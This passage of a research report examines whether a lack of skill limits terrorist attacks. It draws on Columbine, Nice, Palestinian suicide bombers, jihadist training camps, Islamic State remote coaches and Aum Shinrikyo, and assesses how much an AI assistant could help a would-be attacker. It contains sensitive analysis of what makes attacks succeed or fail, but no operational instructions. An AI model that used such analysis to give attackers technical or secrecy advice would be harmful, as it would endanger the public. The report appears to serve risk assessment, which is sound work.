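Skill is easier to separate from intent when the same people try a difficult method and an easy one against the same target, as Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold did at Columbine High School in Colorado on April 20, 1999. Most of the datasets above would exclude them because they were a pair and had no clear political cause.

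The two students who attacked Columbine High School had planned it mainly as a bombing. They placed bombs in the cafeteria, where several hundred people would be at lunch, but the bombs did not explode as intended. They then attacked with guns, killing 12 students and a teacher and wounding more than 20 other people before killing themselves. In a video recorded beforehand, Klebold had said he hoped they would kill 250 people, about 20 times as many as they did.

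Nobody had intervened to stop the bombs. The two attackers had obtained what they thought they needed, got it into the building and stayed committed for about a year. The bombing therefore failed because they lacked technical skill. This hardly limited the shooting, which they carried out minutes later.

The gap between 250 and 13 is still a poor estimate of how many lives their incompetence saved. The larger number was a boast, and bombs that do explode often kill far fewer people than the bomber hopes. Harris and Klebold also killed fewer people with guns than they could have. They killed all 13 victims in roughly the first 15 minutes. For about half an hour after that, they moved around the school with ammunition left, passing rooms where students were hiding, and killed nobody else. Neither skill nor access explains why they stopped, and they seem to have lost the will to go on killing.

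The two left evidence of their first plan in the cafeteria, but one case cannot show how many other attackers who used guns had also wanted to use bombs.

### Nice, 2016

On July 14, 2016, Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel drove a lorry into a crowd celebrating Bastille Day in Nice, France. He killed 86 people and injured more than 400 before police shot him dead. He had worked as a delivery driver, so he already had almost all the technical skill the attack required.

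The Nice attacker killed more people than Breivik, who had spent years preparing, and more than six times as many as Harris and Klebold. A crude weapon usually limits the harm an attacker can do, but that limit can be high when a crowd is dense and poorly protected. The toll in Nice was still exceptional. The New Orleans driver used the same general method against another holiday crowd and killed 14.

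Lahouaiej-Bouhlel still needed practical judgement and enough secrecy to reach the crowd. He also may not have acted entirely alone. The Israeli research institute JISS (2025) cites Nice as an attack with possible ties to a network, and in 2022 a French court convicted eight people connected with him, though none for complicity in the killings. Whatever those people contributed, a lack of technical skill did not prevent him from killing a very large number of people.

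### Skill, secrecy or the wish to do more

Secrecy is the ability that lone actors most visibly lack. In Schuurman and colleagues' sample, 86% told other people about their extremist beliefs, 58% gave someone the impression that they were up to something suspicious and possibly violent, and 26% revealed a specific intention, such as whom they meant to kill. Only 26% took any steps to keep the plot secret. Gill, Horgan and Deckert had also found, in a larger set of cases, that other people generally knew of the attacker's beliefs.

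Carelessness of this kind gives other people a chance to intervene, but they do not always stop the attack. Authorities already suspected 27% of the 55 of involvement in terrorism during the planning, yet most of the 55 went on to strike. The year before Columbine, a family reported Harris's threats to the local sheriff's office. A deputy drafted a request for a search warrant, but the office never took it to a judge.

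Discovery was by far the most common reason that plots failed in England and Wales. The percentages in the 2022 report imply that police or the security services stopped 77 of the 88 attackers who did not complete their plans. Six missed their target, four had a bomb that did not detonate and one lost their nerve. These figures cover groups as well as lone attackers, but police or the security services stopped all 14 of the unsuccessful attackers who had radicalised mostly online.

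Technical failure is therefore rare, as it was in the American plots. Many other attackers never try to build anything, and the hardest question is whether they lack the skill or the wish. Schuurman and colleagues noticed that many lone actors began gathering weapons before they had thought much about a particular attack, and suggest that such people may fit their intentions to their abilities. If so, some attackers who seem to have modest ambitions are in fact limited by a lack of skill. The British attackers who planned bombs despite poor odds show that some people want to do more than they can manage, but we can't tell from these datasets how many knife attackers do too.

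## Palestinian suicide bombers, 2000 to 2005: the measured effect of skill

Unlike lone attackers, the Palestinian suicide bombers of the second intifada, the uprising that began in September 2000, usually relied on the organisations that recruited them to supply explosives and choose targets. These organisations included Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and Fatah. The bomber had to reach the target without arousing suspicion and judge when to act. Because the organisation took care of access and most of the technical work, differences between the bombers' results reflect personal ability more closely than anything in the plot databases does.

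Benmelech and Berrebi (2007), in *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, tried to estimate how much that ability mattered. They used reports by the Israeli Security Agency, the country's domestic intelligence service, on 151 suicide attacks by 168 bombers between September 2000 and August 2005. These were only 0.6% of Palestinian attacks on Israelis in those years, but they killed 515 people, about half of the total deaths.

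The two economists kept the 148 bombers whose age, education and target they could establish. The agency's reports also cover bombers who failed. An earlier study by Berrebi left them out and found that 55% of the bombers with known schooling had gone beyond high school. In the agency's fuller records the share was 18%, still more than twice the share in the Palestinian population.

Nobody tested the bombers' abilities, so Benmelech and Berrebi used age and education as proxies. They assumed that older bombers had gained more general skills, and that those with some higher education were either more able or better trained. Bombers could not improve through experience of the task itself, because each could carry out only one suicide bombing. Their average age was 21, and the youngest was 12.

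The study measured a target's importance by whether it was in a city of more than 50,000 people and whether it was civilian or military. Attacks in the larger cities killed an average of 6.2 people, compared with 1.4 elsewhere. Attacks on civilian targets killed an average of 5.0 people, and attacks on military targets 0.3.

### What age and education were worth

The table gives the main estimates. The figures for deaths cover only the 106 bombers who got through to a target.

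| Outcome | One more year of age | Education beyond high school |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target was in a large city | 4 to 5 points higher | No clear effect |
| Chance that the target was military | No clear effect | 13 to 14 points lower |
| Deaths per attack in large cities | 0.5 more | 1.2 more |
| Deaths per attack in smaller places | No clear effect | 4.7 fewer |
| Injuries per attack | No clear effect | No clear effect |
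| Chance of failing or being caught | 4 to 5 points lower | 15 to 16 points lower |

The last row is the strongest evidence that ability mattered. Benmelech and Berrebi classed 42 of the 148 bombers as caught, and these were on average three years younger than the others. The published percentages imply that 3 of the 27 educated bombers were caught (11%), compared with 39 of the other 121 (32%). If educated and less educated bombers killed the same number of people on average when they weren't caught, this difference alone would mean that educated bombers killed about 31% more people per attempt.

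The figures for deaths are much weaker. In large cities, educated bombers killed an estimated 1.2 or so more people than uneducated ones. Benmelech and Berrebi give this advantage as 5.9, but that is the difference between the effect of education in large cities and its effect in smaller places, which was −4.7. They do not test whether the 1.2 differs from zero, and with 24 educated bombers among the 106, it may well not. The estimate for smaller places is hard to take literally, because the average attack there killed fewer than two people.

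Age seems to have mattered more. On these estimates, a 25-year-old who got through in a large city would kill about 3.7 more people than an 18-year-old, though the underlying estimate just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Oddly, neither age nor education had a clear effect on injuries, which were more than six times as common as deaths. Benmelech and Berrebi suspect that differences in the severity and reporting of injuries hide the effect. The measured effect on deaths could also be partly due to chance.

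### Whether the estimates measure skill

Organisations sent older bombers to bigger cities and educated ones to civilian targets, where almost any bomber would have killed more people. The regressions control for this only crudely, because they put a town of 60,000 in the same category as Jerusalem. The five deadliest bombers who acted singly all struck in large cities. Their average age was 25.8, and three of them held or were studying for a degree. Those three killed 63 people, which adds 2.6 to the average number killed by the 24 educated bombers who got through, so the estimates for education depend heavily on a few attacks.

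Another reason for caution is that the more educated bombers may have had easier missions. The economist Gary Becker had predicted that people with good prospects would refuse missions likely to fail, leaving those to the young and unschooled. Benmelech and Berrebi set out to test this theory and found that older and more educated bombers did fail less often, as Becker expected. But this way of sorting bombers into missions would produce the same pattern even if schooling did nothing for a bomber's performance.

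Education may also be a sign of commitment, as other economists had suggested, and being caught does not always reflect a lack of skill. The "caught" group includes bombers whose device did not go off, those whom soldiers, police or civilians stopped, and those who panicked or backed out. A faulty device is usually the organisation's failure, and backing out is a failure of intent, so only some of the 42 cases bear on the bomber's own competence.

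Timing may matter too. The regression controls include the bomber's organisation and the type of target but not the year, although both the bombers' average age and the defences they faced varied from year to year. If the youngest bombers happened to set out when Israeli security was tightest, they would seem less competent than they were.

Selection by the organisations could bias the estimates in the other direction. If recruiters turned away anyone who seemed incapable, the bombers differed less in ability than volunteers as a whole, and the data understate the effect of ability. Recruiters may also have accepted a less educated volunteer only when he had some other strength, such as steady nerves, which would make education look less useful than it was.

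*Are suicide terrorists different from 'regular militants'?* (2020) compared 209 suicide attackers from Hamas and Islamic Jihad with nearly 1,400 other militants from the two groups. The suicide attackers were better educated but younger, and those from Hamas closely resembled those from Islamic Jihad even though the two groups' other members differed. This resemblance would make sense if both organisations were looking for the same kind of person, though the volunteers may have selected themselves. The attackers' youth is surprising if age improves performance as much as Benmelech and Berrebi's estimates imply, but older militants may have been less willing to die or more useful in other roles.

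### Bad economies and better recruits

In *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2012) extended the records to the end of 2006 and looked at where the abler bombers came from. They were testing the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's idea that when jobs are scarce, more people with skills are willing to join a terrorist organisation, and an organisation with more volunteers than it needs can take the best of them.

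The bombers' characteristics fit the idea. When unemployment in a district rose by one percentage point, the chance that a bomber from there in the next quarter had some higher education rose by about 1.4 points. After unemployment rose, bombers also tended to be older, were more likely to have a record of militant activity, and more often attacked large cities. The unemployment measure includes people who were not looking for work.

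Unemployment had no consistent effect on how many people the bombers killed or injured, or on how often their attacks were thwarted. In some versions of the analysis it went with fewer thwarted attacks and in others with more. The test was too weak to show much about the importance of skill. A typical rise in unemployment, about five percentage points, would increase the share of educated bombers by about seven points. If education lowers the chance of being caught by 16 points, the share of all bombers caught would fall by only about one point, too small a change to detect among 157 bombers.

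Unemployment also had no clear effect on the number of attacks once Benmelech and colleagues allowed for changes from year to year. They cite a field study which found that Hamas had so many volunteers for suicide missions that it struggled to choose among them. Since volunteers were plentiful, the number of attacks must have depended on what the organisations decided to do and were able to carry out.

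Those organisations' recruits were young and mostly unschooled, yet at least half of the 157 bombers, including the thwarted ones, took part in attacks that killed or injured ten or more people. In the American data, only about a quarter of mass-casualty attempts killed or injured even four. Some of the difference is due to the bombers' choice of crowded places. But a lone American who wants to bomb a crowd has to build the bomb, and often fails, while the Palestinian bombers could rely on their organisation's skill instead of their own.

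It also meant that the individual's skill could make less difference. If all 148 bombers in the first study had got through, instead of 106, there would have been 40% more completed attacks. Perfect execution would have quadrupled the successes in the American mass-casualty plots. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since reaching a target is an easier test than hurting four people, but the gap is wide.

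### Whether groups improve with practice

Organisations that send suicide bombers can learn from earlier attacks, even though the bombers themselves cannot. In Benmelech and Berrebi's sample, deaths per attack rose from 2.8 in 2001 to 5.6 in 2003, which is consistent with such learning, but fell to 1.2 in 2005. Because Israel was also adapting during this period, data from this one conflict are not enough to show whether the organisations learned.

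Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, examined 910 groups around the world between 1968 and 2008. They measured a group's experience by the number of attacks it had carried out, and compared groups with equal experience. The median time between a group's first and second attacks was 124 days. By the twelfth attack, the median wait for the next one had dropped to 35 days, and by the twenty-fifth to 21.

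They describe the typical delay between attacks with a power law:

delay ∝ 1 / *k*^β

Here *k* is the number of attacks so far, and β measures how quickly the delay shrinks. The estimate of β is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1, so doubling a group's experience halves the delay. The formula alone would shrink a wait of 124 days to about 10 by the twelfth attack, but the median delays fall more slowly. The database cannot record a delay of less than a day, and this limit, which the full model accounts for, may explain part of the difference. Also, fewer than a quarter of the groups got past ten attacks, and those that did may have been quick from the start.

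A group can attack more often without its members becoming more skilled. Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the acceleration mainly to growth. Attacks bring recruits, who form new cells that plan in parallel. A group with ten cells attacks ten times as often as a group with one, even if each cell takes just as long to prepare an attack. In their simulations of 10,000 groups that grew this way, the delay between attacks shrank in inverse proportion to the number of attacks, as in the fitted model. They argue that β would be above 1 if learning also contributed much.

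The evidence that groups grow is weaker than the evidence that their attacks become more frequent. Factories that become more efficient with practice follow a similar curve, and a mixture of slow growth and some learning could also give a β close to 1. Clauset and Gleditsch found that larger groups attacked more often, but they had usable size estimates for only 80 groups, rounded to a power of ten. Those estimates were of each group's maximum size, so they could not show whether a group grew before it began attacking more often.

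If labour limits the number of attacks, anything that does planners' work could raise that number without making any member more skilled. Clauset and Gleditsch thought that terrorist attacks are hard to mass-produce because people have to plan each one around a particular target. They expected even cyberterrorism to face this limit "without advances in general artificial intelligence".

The number of people killed in a deadly attack did not change with the group's experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed 5.1. The correlation between experience and deaths was −0.024, indistinguishable from zero. Experienced groups killed more people in total because they attacked more often, but deadly attacks by new groups were as likely to be catastrophic as theirs.

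These averages leave out attacks that killed nobody, so they could miss an improvement in how often a group's attacks kill. Suppose a new group kills someone in 20% of its attacks and a veteran group in 60%, with six deaths each time. The veterans then kill 3.6 people per attack and the newcomers 1.2, but both average six deaths per deadly attack. A group that has learned how to kill more people may also choose not to, because, as Clauset and Gleditsch point out, a very bloody attack can provoke a crackdown and put off sympathisers.

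The number of attacks a group has carried out is a rough measure of its skill, because it leaves out what members knew before the first recorded attack. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq attacked at a rapid pace from its first appearance in the data because it had already been operating under another name. Other groups may start with members who fought elsewhere, or may train recruits before sending them out.

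## Manuals, training camps and remote coaches: how jihadist groups tried to pass on skill

A jihadist group that wants attacks in a distant country usually has to rely on recruits with no relevant experience. Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their supporters have tried to teach such people through manuals, in training camps and, from about 2014, by message. An instructor in a camp can watch a student work and correct mistakes, while the reader of a manual has nobody to ask. Remote coaching falls between the two. The results of all three methods give some idea of how much instruction can help a willing novice.

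### Manuals

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, concluded from his research on militants in Britain and Spain that the internet was a good source of written technique (techne) but a poor source of practical know-how (métis). This contradicted the usual view in the 2000s that terrorists could train online without visiting a camp. He thought the lack of practical know-how online was probably one reason why al-Qaeda had made so little use of the internet for training.

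Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) found that the militants he studied had learned mostly from each other, and that hands-on training mattered far more than anything online. Some of their most useful experience had nothing to do with jihad. In his article for the National Institute of Justice, Kenney describes how the men who bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 drew on years of drug dealing, which had given them practice at avoiding the police and criminal contacts, including a former miner who could get explosives. Two of the four London bombers of 2005 had trained in Pakistan, but Kenney attributes much of their secrecy to a lifetime in Britain.

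Even these attackers were far from expert. In *How Terrorists Learn*, a 2009 National Institute of Justice interview, Kenney said he had found basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness" in both attacks. The Madrid bombers' mistakes quickly led investigators to them, which prevented further attacks and kept the group from passing on what it had learned. Secrecy also hinders teaching, because novices seldom meet anyone experienced when a group keeps its members apart. If the same few people choose the target, build the weapon and carry out the attack, nobody has time to become a specialist.

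Kenney's interviews are good evidence of how these militants learned, but weaker evidence of how well someone with only a manual would do, because the best-known attackers in his study had other sources of skill. The fieldwork also predates encrypted messaging apps. Later extremists used the internet much more, but it does not seem to have replaced offline contact. *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States*, a study of 231 people, found that they relied heavily on the internet to meet like-minded people and to learn about what they were planning, but that most remained active offline.

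### Training camps

Camps offer the supervised practice that manuals lack. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Hegghammer (2013) collected 106 jihadist plots to attack targets in the West between 1990 and 2010 to see whether this practice made a difference. Forty-nine of the plots involved at least one veteran, someone who had trained or fought abroad.

Of the plots with a veteran, 14 (29%) led to an attack and 8 (16%) killed someone. Of the 57 without one, 10 (18%) led to an attack and 4 (7%) killed someone. Plots with a veteran were therefore more than twice as likely to kill, but the numbers are small. The 95% range for the difference in the share of deadly plots runs from about 3 percentage points lower with a veteran to 22 points higher. A study by the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, which Hegghammer cites, found that having a veteran doubled the chance that a plot led to an attack.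 It covers most of the same years, so it probably includes many of the same plots.

Training may not explain the whole difference. Most recruits received only basic paramilitary instruction abroad, and few learned to make bombs or spot surveillance. Of the 107 veterans in Hegghammer's data, 45 had said they were leaving to join an insurgency, and only two had said they wanted training for an attack in the West. Al-Qaeda recruited some of the others after they arrived, including the Hamburg students who had originally hoped to fight in Chechnya and became pilots in the September 11 attacks. An organisation that chooses its attackers this way can take the most able and committed, and give them money and a plan as well as training.

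Police stings may exaggerate the difference too. Hegghammer mentions a count in which the authorities had created or greatly assisted 24 of 50 American cases. If those cases mostly involved people who had never been abroad, they lowered the success rate of the untrained without showing anything about their skill.

Later data show no advantage for veterans as a whole. *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation*, a 2022 report by Hamid and Ariza for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), covers 439 people involved in 245 jihadist plots and attacks in eight Western countries from 2014 to 2020. The 66 who had trained or fought abroad completed their attacks about as often as the others, 29% of the time against 28%.

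The length of the stay seemed to matter more. Hamid and Ariza give a success rate of 25% for people who spent less than a month in a training location and 80% for those who spent more than a year. They also state that 56% of the people who stayed more than a year were caught, so the 80% must be the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The share of people who succeeded was about 20% for the short stays and 44% for the long ones, so a long stay went with roughly double the chance of success.

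The published percentages suggest that only about 12 of some 27 long-stay trainees completed an attack, and some of them probably acted together. The Islamic State trained and sent the teams that attacked Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016, and each member of such a team counts as a separate success. The benefit of a year in camp could therefore come largely from one well-organised network. The remaining veterans completed their attacks about 18% of the time, less often than people who had never gone abroad, although chance could easily explain that gap.

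Other researchers had argued that returning fighters attract police attention, making plots easier to detect. Hamid and Ariza reply that returning fighters were no more likely than others to be thwarted. But the rates would also be equal if going abroad had offsetting effects, making people both more capable and more conspicuous, as Kenney's account would suggest.

Some trained attackers reached their targets but still failed. Faisal Shahzad, an American who had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, left a car bomb in Times Square in New York in May 2010, but it did not explode. That December, Taimour Abdelwahhab, who had trained in Iraq, botched a suicide bombing in Stockholm. Nobody had stopped either man beforehand, so a lack of technical skill is the most likely explanation. Both had to apply their training at home, with no instructor to check their work. The man who killed 22 people in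 Manchester in 2017 may also have had some training, in Libya. His was the first successful terrorist bombing in Britain since 2005.

### People who radicalised online

Hamid and Ariza's report is better known for comparing people who radicalised mostly online with those who radicalised mostly offline, through friends, relatives, prisons or mosques. Only 9 of the 77 people in the online group (12%) completed an attack, compared with 68 of the 238 in the offline group (29%). The online group killed 7 people, while the offline group killed 370, many of them in a few very large attacks.

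These figures describe where people adopted the cause, not where they learned to attack. Part of the gap probably reflects differences in secrecy more than technical skill, because several people in the online group looked on social media for help with a plot and found an informant or undercover officer. The offline group succeeded more often even though its members were more likely to be known to the police already.

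People who radicalised offline and acted alone had the highest completion rate, carrying out 60% of their attacks. About three-quarters of them had a criminal record or had been in prison, and a quarter had been foreign fighters. This experience may have given them some of the practical knowledge that Kenney noticed in the Madrid bombers, and may also have made them more willing to use violence.

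Eight other people had apparently radicalised through online propaganda alone, with no known contact with other extremists. All eight completed an attack, but none of them killed anyone. The 100% completion rate is probably misleading, because Hamid and Ariza used this category only when the authorities had publicly described someone this way, and the authorities may be more likely to do so after an attack. Still, the police have little evidence to find when a person talks to nobody.

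### The Islamic State's remote coaches

From about 2014 to 2017, members of the Islamic State tried to guide supporters individually from a distance. HSToday defines a "virtually planned" attack as one in which an operative encourages, instructs or advises the attacker through sustained online contact but has no physical connection with them. Researchers have called these operatives virtual planners, virtual plotters and cybercoaches. According to *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019), the operatives looked for recruits, radicalised them, helped them choose a target and a date, and gave technical help.

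The best-known coach was Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker who worked from Raqqa in Syria until an American airstrike killed him in August 2015. He was one of about a dozen English-speaking operatives who contacted Americans through Twitter and encrypted apps. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (2017), Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens counted 38 plots and attacks in the United States that the Islamic State had inspired between March 2014 and March 2017, and found that at least eight involved a remote coach. In most contacts, the coaches encouraged people and made introductions more than they directed attacks. They also regularly asked attackers for a video pledging allegiance, so that the Islamic State could claim the attack.

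The political scientist John Mueller, writing in *CTC Sentinel* (2017), examined how seven of the American cases had ended and found little support for Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens's claim that the method was a game changer. Only one led to an attack on the intended target. In that case, two men opened fire outside a contest for cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, in 2015, and wounded a security officer before a traffic policeman shot them. In five of the seven cases, the recruit was also in touch with an FBI informant or undercover agent.

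Mueller also discusses work by Petter Nesser and colleagues, who counted 38 plots in Europe with some link to the Islamic State from 2014 to November 2016. Half involved online instruction, and at most three of the plots with online instruction killed anyone. The table lists these cases alongside Hegghammer's earlier plots.

| Plots | Number | Led to an attack | Killed someone |
|---|---|---|---|
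| No veteran, West, 1990–2010 | 57 | 18% | 7% |
| With a veteran, West, 1990–2010 | 49 | 29% | 16% |
| Remote coach, United States, 2015–2016 | 7 | 14% | 0% |
| Remote coach, Europe, 2014–2016 | 19 | Not given | 16% |

Two of the three deadly cases that make European coaches look about as useful as a veteran are doubtful. Amedy Coulibaly, who killed five people in and around Paris in January 2015, had belonged to a jihadist network for years and had little need for coaching. In another case, the killing of two people at a policeman's home, investigators only suspected a coach's influence. The third case, the murder of an elderly priest in northern France by two teenagers with knives, required very little technical skill. The American figure is no firmer, since one attack in seven is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 60%.

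The deadliest attacks of those years did not depend on remote coaches. No known coach guided the San Bernardino shooting of 2015 or the Orlando nightclub shooting of 2016, which together killed 63 people, and by late 2017 no evidence had emerged that the driver in Nice had been in contact with terrorists overseas. Coaching may still be useful, because people who look for a coach may be less capable to begin with and do badly even with help. Some coached attacks may also have been attributed to lone actors because investigators never recovered the messages.

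### What the coaches could and could not supply

Mueller thinks the method had weaknesses that better coaches could not easily have overcome. A coach could not meet recruits to judge their ability, did not know the area and had little control over what they did. Many of the recruits were careless or troubled. One of them, Emanuel Lutchman of Rochester, New York, was mentally ill and had no money, and all three of his supposed accomplices worked for the FBI. In India, coaches spent 17 months on a small group of sympathisers. The weapons they arranged were unusable, and the recruits could not do the task shown in an instructional video. The police, who had been listening to their calls, then arrested them.

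Contacting a coach was also dangerous. An attacker and a coach could encrypt their messages once they were in touch, but they first had to find each other, usually in public on social media, where the FBI was also looking.

Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, see the early failures as part of a learning process. They argue that groups often do badly with a new technology at first, then improve until governments and companies find a response. Hussain's recruits were almost always arrested, partly because he contacted so many of them through Twitter. Later coaches used secure apps more, and some of their recruits reached their targets. This account fits the change in Europe better than the American record, where coached plots fell from six in 2015 to one in 2016. Its main examples of success are also open to question. One is the 2016 Brussels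 bombing, which Mueller attributes to a team that the Islamic State had trained in person.

Another case is a suicide bombing in Germany in July 2016. Mohammed Daleel was on his way to attack a music festival when he told his coach he was having doubts. The coach pressed him to carry on and choose a different target. Daleel did, killing himself and wounding 15 people. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues believe Daleel might have given up if he had been alone. The coach's decisive contribution at that moment was to strengthen Daleel's intent, and the messages they quote contain no technical help.

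The coaches in the 2017 plot against an airliner leaving Sydney supplied much more. According to officials in Australia and Lebanon, whose accounts differ in places, an Islamic State commander in Syria asked his brothers in Australia to carry out an attack and put them in touch with a coach. The group sent them instructions, materials and partly assembled components from Turkey, and the brothers built a device. One brother was due to fly to the Middle East on 15 July with the device in his luggage. Australian police believe he did not know it was there.

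The plotters called off the attack before he boarded. The Lebanese interior minister attributed this to a routine airline rule that neither the brothers nor their coach had considered. The others took the device apart and were in the early stages of work on a second weapon when police arrested them. Australian courts later convicted two of the brothers.

The organisation had dealt with access and much of the technical work, but the plot still went wrong through poor practical judgement. Australian police described the device as fully functioning but were confident that airport security would have found it. Mueller points out that police had to test a copy because the original no longer existed. A relative introduced the brothers to their coach, so unlike most coached recruits, they did not have to look for one in public. Even so, Lebanese officials say they had been monitoring the family's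 phones since 2016.

An arrest does not necessarily end the danger from a coached recruit. The American in the 2016 case was Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, a former member of the US National Guard. His coach sent him $700 and introduced him to a supposed ally who was actually an FBI informant. Jalloh was sentenced to 11 years in prison. The sting stopped that plot but did not end his interest in the cause, and in March 2026 he entered a classroom of trainee military officers at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Meleagrou-Hitchens (2026), in *How Jihadism Takes Root in Liberal Democracies*, cites the case as an example of the Islamic State's lasting appeal.

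Young supporters have since encouraged each other. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State* cites a United Nations report that European authorities had broken up four cells made up of 25 minors, who belonged to the same online groups and were close to carrying out attacks. Like most of the coached plots, these plots were foiled, so there is little evidence of whether the teenagers could have succeeded.

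### How an AI assistant compares

Broekaret and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists tend to take up technologies that are cheap, easy to get and simple to use. An AI assistant fits that description much better than a training camp does. Like a manual, it is available at any hour, and like a coach, it can answer questions and respond when something goes wrong.

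Being able to ask an assistant for help partly answers Kenney's objection to learning from the internet. A reader whose results do not match the manual is stuck, whereas someone using an assistant can describe the problem and ask what to do next. But the assistant depends on that description, and a novice may leave out the detail that matters. An instructor standing beside the student can notice a mistake the student has missed. The user of an assistant also still has to practise, with the same risk that a neighbour will notice.

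An AI assistant has no experience, but the Islamic State's coaches often had little either. Hussain's background was in hacking, and the recruits in India made no progress with the help they received. On many technical subjects, a current AI model would provide far more information than Hussain could. It would offer less of an advantage over a veteran who had done the work many times, and it would have little information about a particular street or building unless the user described it.

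The bigger difference may be secrecy. Recruits had to find a coach before getting any help, and several came to the FBI's attention while searching. Someone with an AI assistant can skip that search and the risk of meeting an informant through it. However, the company that runs the assistant may notice the conversation, and can refuse to help or tell the police. Many lone attackers also give themselves away to friends and family, and an assistant would not prevent that unless they asked it about secrecy and followed its advice.

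Coaches gave recruits a sense of belonging to a cause, and in Germany, Daleel's coach kept him from backing out. AI companies train their assistants to discourage violence, so someone whose will is weak would usually be worse off with an assistant than with a coach. Someone with firm intent would lose much less from the switch. An assistant also can't supply bomb parts, which the Sydney plotters received by post.

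Hamid and Ariza's eight isolated attackers may be the closest precedent for someone whose only help is an AI assistant. They carried out their attacks without being stopped, but killed nobody. An assistant could have given them technical advice while leaving them just as isolated, and therefore just as hard to detect.

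## Aum Shinrikyo, 1990 to 1995: money, scientists and repeated failure

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had nearly everything the Islamic State's coached recruits lacked. It had thousands of followers, millions of dollars, its own laboratories and several trained scientists, and for most of five years the police did not know it was making weapons. Yet its biological attacks are not known to have hurt anyone, and its two large chemical attacks together killed 22 people, about a quarter as many as one man killed with a lorry in Nice.

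Most of what outsiders know about the inside of these programmes comes from the sect's former leaders. *Aum Shinrikyo* (second edition 2012, first published 2011), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, draws on interviews and correspondence with them, including some on death row. Nobody seems to have questioned these leaders closely about biological weapons before. Bleek points out in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Japanese investigators cared more about the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties.

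The interviewees were recalling events from well over a decade earlier, and some had reason to make themselves look harmless or clever. One of the most important, a doctor named Tomomasa Nakagawa, can no longer clarify what remains uncertain because Japan executed him, along with six other members, on 6 July 2018. Bleek worked on the early stages of the research, so his analysis is not an independent check on it.

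### The turn to violence

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist born Chizuo Matsumoto, founded Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By Bleek's figures, it had about 4,000 members in 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with about two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018), the members included top science students, and many gave the sect much of their wealth and time.

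Aum's violence began with the cover-up of an accidental death in late 1988, when a follower drowned during a ritual and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Early the next year, members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave. A few months later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone in the inner circle to leave, because they had all taken part. About a dozen people in that circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for.

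Asahara had been predicting an apocalypse since 1985. At first he taught that his followers could avert it, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

The sect's later plans mixed science with science fiction. Members were interested in plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes. The sect bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium, and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Bleek sees the same short attention span and impatience with technical problems in these purchases as in the biological programme.

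### Biological attacks that harmed nobody

Aum first chose botulinum toxin because a follower had told Asahara that it was the most potent poison. In 1990 members produced about 450 tonnes of liquid, by Danzig and colleagues' estimate, and released some of it near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice.

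The sect had good reason to suspect that the liquid was harmless. It had no effect on laboratory animals, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning. Bleek thinks it most likely that Aum never had the right organism. The Strategist says the sect produced large amounts of toxin, which is probably an overstatement.

That autumn the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police did not know that the sect was building chemical weapons facilities on the land, or that it had a biological weapons programme. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

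Aum resumed its biological weapons work in 1992, apparently on Asahara's whim, and switched to anthrax. In 1993 members released tonnes of material over a residential district of Tokyo, and later from a vehicle elsewhere in the city. Neighbours complained about the smell. Some birds and pets died, though nobody has shown that the release killed them, and no person is known to have been harmed. Police took samples at the time but did not have them tested until after the subway attack, almost two years later.

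The material could not have caused the disease the sect hoped for. Two members said that those working on the project knew this and planned to make it more dangerous, which Bleek judges was almost certainly beyond their ability. Later in 1993 the sect returned to botulinum toxin and tried it on individuals and at a subway station, again without effect.

Asahara eventually decided that American officials had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting time on them. Bleek doubts there was any such plot, but Asahara was right that the weapons were not working for Aum.

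### The chemical attacks

The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and gradually replaced it. Its main product was sarin, a nerve agent. The sect also made small quantities of several other agents and used some of them in attempted assassinations. Bleek describes these attempts as consistently unsuccessful, although Japanese courts found that members had killed a man in Osaka with one of these agents in December 1994.

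On 27 June 1994, members released sarin in Matsumoto near the homes of three judges hearing a case against the sect. The judges survived, but seven other people died within days and hundreds were injured. Police suspected a local man, Yoshiyuki Kono, whose wife was among the most seriously hurt, and did not connect the attack to Aum for months.

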